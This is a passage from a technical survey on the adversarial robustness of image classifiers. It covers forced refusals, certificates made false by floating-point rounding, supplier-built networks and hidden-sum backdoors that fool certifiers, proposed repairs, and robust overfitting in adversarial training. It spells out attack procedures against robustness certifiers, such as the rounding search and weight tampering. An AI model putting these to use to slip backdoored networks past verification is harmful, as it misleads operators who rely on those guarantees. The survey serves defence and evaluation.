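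Some researchers exclude refusals from their tests for this reason. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses randomized smoothing to limit what an attacker can learn from a classifier's answers. In two of its experiments, the classifier always had to return a label, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier refused to answer.

Whether a refusal is safe depends on how much the fallback can handle. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that sends uncertified malware scans to human reviewers. Suppose the store receives 10,000 apps a day, normally refuses 2% of them and has enough staff to review 300. If an attacker hides a trigger in a code library that 1,000 of those apps use, the reviewers face 1,180 cases a day and fall behind by 880. Security updates wait in the same queue. The store may then be tempted to release apps without review, which would help malware distributors.

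Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. Few operators could afford to use people for this, since the classifier was meant to save their labour. A weaker model is cheap enough, but the attacker can choose which inputs reach it and may be able to fool it.

Anyone who submits their own inputs can also cause refusals without these methods, for example by uploading pictures of pure noise. Limiting submissions per user would help against that. Forced refusals are a more serious threat when the attacker alters something other people rely on, such as a road sign or a shared code library, or when obvious junk would attract attention.

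Lorenz and colleagues also call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can make a system refuse. For small changes to incoming inputs, the share of test inputs certified at 2ε provides an estimate of this worst case, which an operator can use to plan the fallback's capacity. The estimate does not cover backdoors, because the trigger exceeds the budget and does not appear in the test set.

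## Certificates made false by computer arithmetic

Spoofed certificates and forced refusals exploit true guarantees. A certificate's guarantee can also be false, because its proof assumes exact arithmetic while certifiers and networks compute with rounded numbers.

A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 64-bit format keeps 53 significant digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only every second whole number. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a short example of the consequences. In 64-bit arithmetic,

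2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

Suppose a computer evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right in the 64-bit format. It cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, so it rounds the sum to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0 instead of 1. Evaluating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the right answer. In the 32-bit format, which is common for neural networks, the same error occurs at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the exact certified radius at an input x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the decision boundary. The program rounds every product and sum, the square root and the division, so the computed radius may be slightly too large. The computed ball then extends past the boundary, and the certificate is false for the inputs in the ball that lie on the other side.

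Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding affects both the certifier's calculation and the network itself, whose computed label may differ from the label it would give in exact arithmetic. Even a certifier that makes no rounding errors can therefore issue a false certificate.

### False certificates on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, an exact certifier that turns the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a commercial solver. They used small, adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, rounding errors made the network's scores jump irregularly, although no unit had switched on or off.

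To exploit rounding errors, the attacker needs a picture that only just passes certification, so they darken a certified test picture until MIPVerify would reject a version darker by one part in ten million. The attacker then uses MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings this picture closest to another label. After that change, the correct label should still score highest, but its lead may be smaller than the rounding error. Finally, the attacker makes random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches, keeps those that reduce the lead, and continues until the network outputs another label.

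Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset with five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. They found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of them. All 82 were for darkened pictures that the attacker had prepared, so the experiment did not refute any certificate for an original test picture.

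Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test pictures. Their rounding search has three steps:

1. Find the direction that leads to the decision boundary by the shortest route. For a linear classifier, this is the direction of the weight vector. A network with ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is linear in a small region around each input, so the attacker uses the local weights and updates them along the way.
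2. Move the picture in that direction by exactly the computed radius.
3. Replace each coordinate of the change at random with one of the nearest floating-point numbers above or below it. Repeat this thousands of times, and check whether any version gets a different label while its length is still within the radius.

The last step is necessary because the gap between the computed and the true radius is very narrow, and PGD follows the gradient, which doesn't reflect rounding errors.

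Rounding may make the computed length of the change smaller than its true length. In the weak threat model of Jin and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the length computed by ordinary software is within the certified radius. In their strong threat model, an upper bound on the true length must be within that radius. Only the strong model's condition guarantees that the altered picture lies inside the certified ball.

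| Classifier | Weak threat model | Strong threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden units, exact certifier | 15.8% | not tested |

The success rate for random linear classifiers levels off at about 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. The researchers also trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. The weak attack worked on 44 of them and the strong attack on 11. Each classifier had about 2,000 test images, so 0.16% is about three images.

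In the neural-network experiment, the attacker first moved a picture in tiny steps until its label changed, then ran the certifier on the original picture at exactly that distance. The certifier should have rejected every picture, but it certified 1,531 of 9,671. The rate rose to 61% for a network trained with only positive weights in its hidden layers. A conservative certifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 2.6% of pictures on a network with a single hidden unit.

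These success rates count false certificates but do not measure the size of the errors. In one published example, the classifier's certified radius was 333.6087764918925 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the attack succeeded with a change of computed length 333.6087764918924, which differs only in the 13th decimal place. An attacker gains almost nothing from this, since a slightly longer change would have fooled the classifier without contradicting the certificate. The error matters to someone who needs the guarantee to be literally true, but not to someone deciding whether a picture is safe from small changes.

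Murray's tests on ordinary networks also found only tiny errors. These tests used the certifier from Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, which calculates Lipschitz certificates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true distance to the boundary, but not always by enough to cover the network's rounding errors. On each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray collected 30 false certificates, with radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A separate PGD search at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, restricted to genuine test pictures and 8-bit pixel values, found none, though it could have missed some.

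### Why subtracting a small margin is not enough

Jin and colleagues reject reporting a slightly smaller radius, such as R − 0.1, as a remedy because the rounding error depends on the classifier and the input. They constructed a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and set its offset and every input value to 3.3 × 10⁹. With up to 1,000 input values, the error in the computed radius reached about 1,000.

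This example is less alarming than it sounds, because the radius is enormous too. With 1,000 input values it is

(1,000 × 10.89 + 3.3 × 10⁹) / (3.3 × 10⁻⁹ × √1,000) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶

Near this value, consecutive 64-bit floating-point numbers are 4 apart, so subtracting 0.1 does not change the stored radius. The error is about three parts in 10¹⁴, and reducing the radius by one part in a million would have offset it.

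A proportional margin can also fail when large numbers cancel. In the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the error is as large as the correct answer. For an ordinarily trained network, a generous margin would probably cover every rounding error. But choosing the margin safely requires a bound on the error, and a certifier with such a bound can subtract it directly. If an attacker supplied the network, any margin fixed in advance may be too small.

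### Networks built to deceive a certifier

Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a certifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. The supplier can choose weights that make rounding errors large.

Their own example targets CROWN, a conservative certifier based on bound propagation. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for pictures so close to the limit. To make it issue a false certificate, they built a network with two output scores. One is always 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a unit whose offset makes it output 0, in exact arithmetic, for every allowed change to the input. CROWN proves this and issues a certificate. When the network runs, rounding errors can lift the second score above 10⁻⁷ and change the label. Scores this small would look suspicious, but the supplier can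 multiply them by 10⁷ and limit them to the range from −2 to 2.

Murray showed that a supplier can also tamper with a useful network. The attack adds a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier, then adjusts the output layer's offsets to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the network. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes fine detail before the cancellation. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another picture within the radius that got a different label. Similar changes to Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. Unlike the errors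 on ordinary networks, these false certificates affect unaltered test pictures at the usual radii.

Rounding can also make a Lipschitz certifier compute a bound of zero on a network's sensitivity to its input. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that has one input x and two weights, t and −t, where t ≈ 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ is the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision. The scores are tx and −tx, so the label changes at x = 0, and the gap between the scores changes at the small but nonzero rate 2t. A certifier that other researchers had released in 2021 computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for this network, which would mean that no change to the input can affect the scores. It therefore certified every output at every radius, even at x = 0. The likely cause is that the calculation squares the weights. The square is about 10⁻⁷⁶, far below the smallest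 positive 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to 0.

### The certified network and the deployed one

A certifier that handles all of its own rounding correctly may still describe a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs. Szász and colleagues call a certifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact network's output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed network outputs. Consider the sum

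1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

Adding from left to right gives exactly 4, because the 64-bit format can store every intermediate result. Interval arithmetic in this order returns [4, 4], which contains the exact answer. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones loses each of them to rounding and outputs 0. The certifier works correctly, but its interval does not contain the deployed result.

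Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures processed together. It may also vary between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic contains the deployed output if it uses the same order, precision and rounding as the machine. They also prove that a certifier that picks one order can miss some possible outputs if the machine may use any order. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them does not fix this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is computationally intractable in general.

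To test existing certifiers, they hid sums like this one in an MNIST network to act as detectors. If the sum gives the expected result, the network classifies 98.11% of test pictures correctly. Otherwise, a backdoor changes the labels and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The trigger is a property of the machine, so the input needs no mark. One network detects 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and three others detect the order of addition. For the easiest of the three, ordinary interval arithmetic produces an interval wide enough to include the triggering value.

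The table shows which certifiers failed to detect the backdoor in at least one of 100 test images. It also includes an earlier network that Zombori and colleagues built in 2021 to exploit numerical errors in an exact certifier's solver.

| Certifier | Zombori's network | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | fooled | fooled | not fooled | fooled | fooled |
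| MN-BaB | fooled | fooled | not fooled | fooled | fooled |
| β-CROWN | not fooled | fooled | not fooled | fooled | fooled |
| GCP-CROWN | not fooled | fooled | not fooled | fooled | fooled |
| DeepPoly | not fooled | fooled | not fooled | not fooled | fooled |
| RefinePoly | fooled | fooled | not fooled | not fooled | fooled |
| DeepZ | not fooled | fooled | not fooled | not fooled | fooled |
| RefineZono | solver failed | fooled | not fooled | not fooled | fooled |

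Zombori's network fooled only certifiers that rely on an optimisation solver, because it works by misleading the solver, and pure bound propagation doesn't use one. The precision network and the hardest order network fooled all eight certifiers. No theorem guarantees the successes on the harder order network, so Szász and colleagues attribute them to luck, such as unusually wide intervals.

Two networks fooled every certifier. One used a precision attack, which an operator can avoid by certifying the network at the precision it will use. The other, the hardest order network, never triggered in any of the eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size tested, so its certificates would have been true in all of them. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order that a complex system might use. The easier order networks support this reply because they did trigger in some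 settings. On one graphics processor, the easy network's accuracy was 0.11% on pictures received one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten. The harder one triggered in one of the eight settings, and four of the eight certifiers failed to detect its backdoor.

### Rounding and random numbers in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds sampling error to rounding error, which makes failures harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues ran their rounding search against a small smoothed MNIST classifier at a failure rate of 0.001 and reported success for up to 21% of certified pictures. They acknowledge that they did not separate the two errors. The results suggest that most of these successes came from sampling. With noise of σ = 3, the success rate fell from 8.8% when the classifier took 100 votes per picture to 0.4% when it took 10,000, and more votes reduce sampling error but not rounding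 error. Near the edge of the certified ball the vote can be close, so 100 votes will sometimes give the wrong winner. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each picture and needed only one wrong winner to succeed.

Rounding can nevertheless break the smoothing proof, which assumes that the noise can take any value. Suppose that a generator produces only multiples of 1/1024 and that the input is a single number. Noisy copies of the input 0 are then all multiples of 1/1024, while noisy copies of 1/2048 never are. A base classifier that labels multiples of 1/1024 as A and all other values as B will vote unanimously at both inputs. With 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, the certifier gives each input a radius of about 1.9, although the two have different labels and are only 0.0005 apart. True Gaussian noise would not allow this, because the noisy copies of both inputs would cover the same values.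 Real generators take much finer steps, and an ordinary network does not check the last digits of its input, so this weakness mainly concerns classifiers built to exploit it.

The certificate also depends on the quality of the random numbers. If a faulty or tampered generator produced noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 while the certifier assumed 0.5, a vote share of 0.9 would yield a reported radius of 0.64, twice the 0.32 that the proof supports. Checking the noise's standard deviation would expose this change but might miss a subtler one. Predictable noise is also a problem, because the failure rate of 0.001 assumes that the input was chosen independently of the noise. An attacker who can predict the noise can try thousands of inputs in private and submit one for which the sample is misleading.

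### Repairs and their costs

Jin and colleagues propose that certifiers use rounded interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with an interval and, after every operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It then reports the lower end of the radius's interval, so the exact radius cannot be smaller than the reported one. With this change, their attack failed on every random linear classifier they tested. They demonstrated the repair only on linear models, and it covers rounding in the certifier but not the deployment differences that Szász and colleagues exploit.

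The certifier of Tobler and colleagues avoids its own rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. This also protects against ordinary programming mistakes, which can do more damage than rounding. The 2021 certifier that computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 had two such mistakes:

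- **Normalisation.** The program added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made its sensitivity estimates too low for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the pictures it had certified.
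- **Ties.** The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on a decision boundary.

On an MNIST network trained for this kind of certificate, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of test pictures at radius 0.3, almost the same as the earlier program's 95.76%. Its main drawback was the time needed to compute the Lipschitz bounds, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, and its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which is the assumption that Murray's false certificates exploit.

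Murray's repair adds the network's rounding to the certificate. A Lipschitz constant alone cannot do this, because rounding may make the scores jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant K of the exact network, which here limits how fast the predicted label's lead over another label can change, and subtracts separate bounds on the rounding error. The certifier approves an input at radius ε if, for every other label,

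lead − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the received input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The certifier calculates both layer by layer and checks that no number is too large for the format. If the lead is 3, K = 10 and ε = 0.2, the older check passes by a margin of 1, so the new one passes if E₁ + E₂ is less than 1.

Before deployment, the operator can tighten these bounds by measuring how far the network's 32-bit results differ from its 64-bit results. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

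| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Network's rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding bounds grow with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 image vectors are long relative to the radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost less than one point on another version of EMNIST. The repair did not reduce accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic its bounds were so loose that it certified nothing.

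The new certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection. It also cut the CIFAR-10 calculation from 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that produced these results has no such proof. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

Murray's error bounds hold for any order of addition, so they cover one of the differences that Szász and colleagues exploit, although the machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order. The certifier would presumably reject networks with hidden sums like theirs, because weights near 2⁵³ would make the rounding bounds enormous, but Murray did not test this. The theory does not cover chips that mix several precisions or some fast methods for computing layers.

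Other certifiers that account for the network's rounding have had greater limitations. In Murray's comparison, GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, reached a certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST in its 32-bit mode but at most 0.02% on four other test sets. Murray also describes FMIPVerify, which extends mixed-integer programming to floating-point networks. Its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, using networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

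Jia and Rinard consider using exact solvers for mixed-integer programs, but doubt that these would be fast enough, and the results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They suggest instead restricting the network's weights and the values passed between layers to multiples of fixed steps. Every exact sum is then a multiple of a known step, such as 0.001. If the computer's error is always below 0.0005, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition, so the certifier and the network agree completely. The drawback is that the network is coarser, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

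## Robust overfitting and how it was measured

Adversarial training comes without a certificate, so the evidence for it is a network's accuracy under attack. A network that resists the attacks it meets in training can still fail later, in three ways:

- **On new data.** The network resists attacks on its training pictures but not the same attacks on pictures it has never seen. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack falls on test data while further training continues to raise it on the training data.
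- **Against stronger attacks.** The network resists its training attack but not a more thorough attack with the same budget, even on its training pictures. The extreme case is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that can occur during training on single-step attacks.
- **Under other kinds of change.** The network resists changes within one norm's budget but not within another's, or it fails when someone rotates the picture.

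A network trained against one kind of change can still fail under another. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained two large CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one against ℓ2 changes of up to 128/255 (about 0.5) and the other against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The first classified 84.9% of test pictures correctly under ℓ2 attacks within its training budget. The second classified only 69.8% correctly under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, according to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

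Robust overfitting became widely known through *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), which also explained how to distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting. A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter also trained a network on single-step attacks, with steps small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 test images still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

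*Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) attributes the decline in robust accuracy on test data to training attacks that become too weak as training goes on. But the decline appears even when researchers test every version of the network with the same attack, so they can measure it without agreeing on its cause.

### Accuracy at the best and last epochs

Rice and colleagues used the image datasets SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. On the three smaller datasets, they trained against a 10-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, a standard medium-sized design, but the CIFAR-10 network for the ℓ∞ budget was a much larger Wide ResNet.

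Training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lasted 200 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. The table shows accuracies converted from the published error rates. "Best" refers to the epoch with the highest test accuracy under attack, and "last" refers to the average of the final five epochs.

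| Test set and budget | Under attack, best | Under attack, last | Fall (points) | Unaltered, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% → 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% → 54.1% |
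| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% → 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 (budget unclear) | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% → 36.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the network became less robust to attacks on test pictures during the second half of training. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly over the same period and its loss on attacked training pictures kept falling, so an engineer who watched only those two measures would have missed the decline.

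The paper's tables cover only test data, and its training errors are shown as curves. Wang and colleagues later trained a similar CIFAR-10 network and reported that its training loss approached zero and that its accuracy under attack was nearly 60 points higher on training pictures than on test pictures. That gap is slightly too large, because with a test accuracy of 46.5% it could be at most 53.5 points. Still, the network apparently resisted almost every attack on its training pictures but fewer than half of those on new ones.

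Their experiment also confirmed that the decline does not depend on one particular attack. Between the best and last epochs, accuracy fell by 9.2 points under 40-step PGD and by 9.1 points under AutoAttack.

Some of the fall in each row of the table is due to chance, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually better than an average of five. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation over the last five epochs was only 0.4 points. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ budget, it was 8.9 points, so the fall of 22.8 points is a rough figure.

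There are other reasons to be cautious about the ImageNet results. Rice and colleagues continued training two networks that other researchers had released, rather than training their own from scratch. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy first rose from 33.6% to 37.3% and then fell. Both networks also became much less accurate on unaltered images, so the decline was not limited to robustness. The paper also reports the ℓ2 budget inconsistently, as 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in its main text and 3 in its appendix.

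In ordinary training, engineers usually train for as long as they can. Even if a network comes to fit every training picture perfectly, its accuracy on new pictures typically stays level or keeps improving. Before 2020, many researchers carried this habit of long training over to adversarial training.

### Why the decline follows a drop in the learning rate

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack jumped just after the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, then began a long decline. A plausible explanation is that at a high learning rate, each batch of images changes the weights so much that it partly undoes the effect of earlier batches, so the network mostly retains patterns that many images share. At a lower rate, the network can use these shared patterns more precisely, which helps on new images. But it can also retain small adjustments that suit only particular training images, and these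 accumulate over further epochs.

The SVHN results fit this account. Training on SVHN started at a learning rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reached only at epoch 100, and robust test performance began to decline before the rate was lowered. With the ℓ2 budget, the decline began after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues infer that robust overfitting starts once the learning rate is below some threshold. The threshold apparently differs between settings, since the ℓ2 network's performance on ImageNet hardly changed until they lowered its rate to 0.001.

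They then tried to avoid the problem by lowering the learning rate more gradually, either in small steps, linearly or along a cosine curve. Accuracy under attack changed more smoothly but still declined, and its peak was lower than with the sudden drop. A larger drop also gave a higher peak. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best epoch reached 50.7% when the rate fell to 0.05, 53.3% when it fell to 0.01 and 54.0% when it fell to 0.006. The sudden drop therefore produces the most robust network but also starts the decline in robustness, so an engineer has to save the network soon afterwards.

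### Early stopping against newer algorithms

Early stopping means keeping the version of the network from its best epoch instead of its last. Rice and colleagues used it to re-examine TRADES, a 2019 training method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, and researchers regarded this as a large improvement on ordinary adversarial training.

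With the same attack and network design, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% accuracy. TRADES had also benefited from early stopping, because its public code ended training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for a full 200-epoch schedule, its accuracy under their slightly stronger attack fell from 55.0% to 49.4%, close to the 48.6% of ordinary adversarial training run to the end.

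Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from comparing a network saved near its peak with one saved long after. The abstract more broadly claims that early stopping can match "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements", but the paper examines only TRADES in this detail.

The researchers also tested standard ways of preventing overfitting, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise large weights. Cutout blanks out a square of each training picture, and mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled pictures from outside CIFAR-10 and uses an ordinary classifier to label them.

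| Method | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3% | 53.1% (chosen epoch) |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised data | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The paper's two tables disagree about the last figure for ℓ2 regularisation. None of these methods did better than early stopping alone when run to the end of training. Stronger regularisation removed the decline, but only by making the network fit training and test pictures equally badly. Extra data was the only method that clearly raised the peak. The last figure for extra data is an average over epochs whose results varied by several points, and Rice and colleagues attribute the gap in that row mainly to this variation rather than to a steady decline.

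### Why double descent does not explain the decline

As a neural network gets larger, its error on new data often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Longer training might have the same effect, since it also allows a closer fit to the training data. If so, the decline in robustness would be a temporary rise in error that still more training could reverse.

Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths and found that the error under attack showed double descent as width increased. Larger networks were more robust, but at every width the last epochs were clearly worse than the best one. Doubling the usual width from 10 to 20 raised the best accuracy under attack from 56.8% to 58.2% and the last from 48.6% to 51.2%, which still left a fall of 7 points. Double descent in network size can evidently occur alongside robust overfitting, and it gives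 no reason to expect that longer training will reverse the overfitting.

### Choosing when to stop

Picking the epoch with the highest accuracy on the test set biases the result upwards, because some of that epoch's lead is luck on those particular pictures. The test set can then no longer serve as an independent check. The training set can't be used to choose the epoch either, because accuracy under attack keeps rising there. The engineer can instead choose using a validation set, a group of labelled pictures kept out of both training and the final test.

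Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. Its test accuracy under attack was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint they would have picked using the test set. Selecting on the test set would therefore have introduced only a small bias here. The bias could be much larger when accuracy jumps between epochs, as accuracy did with the semi-supervised data and on ImageNet.

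### Larger and smaller perturbation budgets

Adversarial training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, where test accuracy seldom declines late in training, so one would expect the decline to grow with the budget. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Their curves show that accuracy under attack rose throughout training on the training images. On test images, it later declined, slightly at 2/255 and more severely at the larger budgets.

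This also fits the smaller drops that Rice and colleagues found with ℓ2 budgets. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes more than three times as large in ℓ2 distance as the ℓ2 budget of 128/255 does. The comparison is only suggestive, because each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't.

Above 8/255, the trend appears to reverse:

| ℓ∞ budget | Under attack, best | Under attack, last | Fall (points) | Fall as a share of the best |
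|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

As the last column shows, the networks lost about a tenth of their best accuracy at all three budgets. This suggests that the falls in accuracy shrink at larger budgets simply because the best accuracy is lower there. Wei and colleagues instead take the shrinking falls as a sign that very large budgets reduce robust overfitting, and connect this to which visual features the network learns.

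### Training on millions of generated pictures

By 2023, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained mostly on images generated by diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, so their method needed no outside data. They measured how the number of generated images affected robust overfitting in a Wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The accuracies below are against a 40-step PGD attack.

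| Generated pictures | Best epoch | Under attack, best | Under attack, last | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.7% | 46.5% | 9.2 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 57.0% | 50.0% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.9% | 55.0% | 4.9 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.7% | 60.3% | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.9% | 63.7% | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.7% | 64.5% | 0.2 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.4% | 65.2% | 0.1 |

With 500,000 or more generated images, the decline nearly disappeared. Early stopping then made little difference, and longer training helped again. With 20 million generated images, final accuracy rose from 64.8% with 400 epochs of training to 68.4% with 2,400. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs slightly lowered final accuracy.

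Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 pictures per epoch regardless of the collection's size. For collections of up to a million generated pictures, 35,000 of those 50,000 were generated, so over 400 epochs the network saw about 14 million generated pictures, counting repeats. Each generated picture appeared about 280 times if the collection held 50,000, but only 14 times if it held a million. As the collection grew, the network had fewer chances to memorise any one picture, and its accuracy on the training data fell. The gains may flatten out at the bottom of the table because a run of this length cannot use most of a collection of 50 million.

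Later work extended this approach to much larger runs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a run that beat the previous record using only generated pictures, each shown once. A network trained this way cannot overfit to repeated pictures, though it may still learn peculiarities of the generator. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiable networks, the best CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million generated pictures and reaches 74% accuracy under attack. More data has therefore removed the decline, but networks are still not fully robust.

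It is less certain that the largest networks show no decline, because hardly any papers report accuracy for them at both the best and the last epoch. Wang and colleagues made that comparison only for their smaller architecture. A larger network can memorise more, so it might need more than 500,000 pictures to avoid the decline. Results from Huang and colleagues are encouraging but indirect. They trained large networks, including vision transformers, on up to 50 million generated pictures for as many as 2,400 epochs, and reached 72.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. They call generated data arguably the most effective remedy so far, but they do not report the fall from best to last epoch either.

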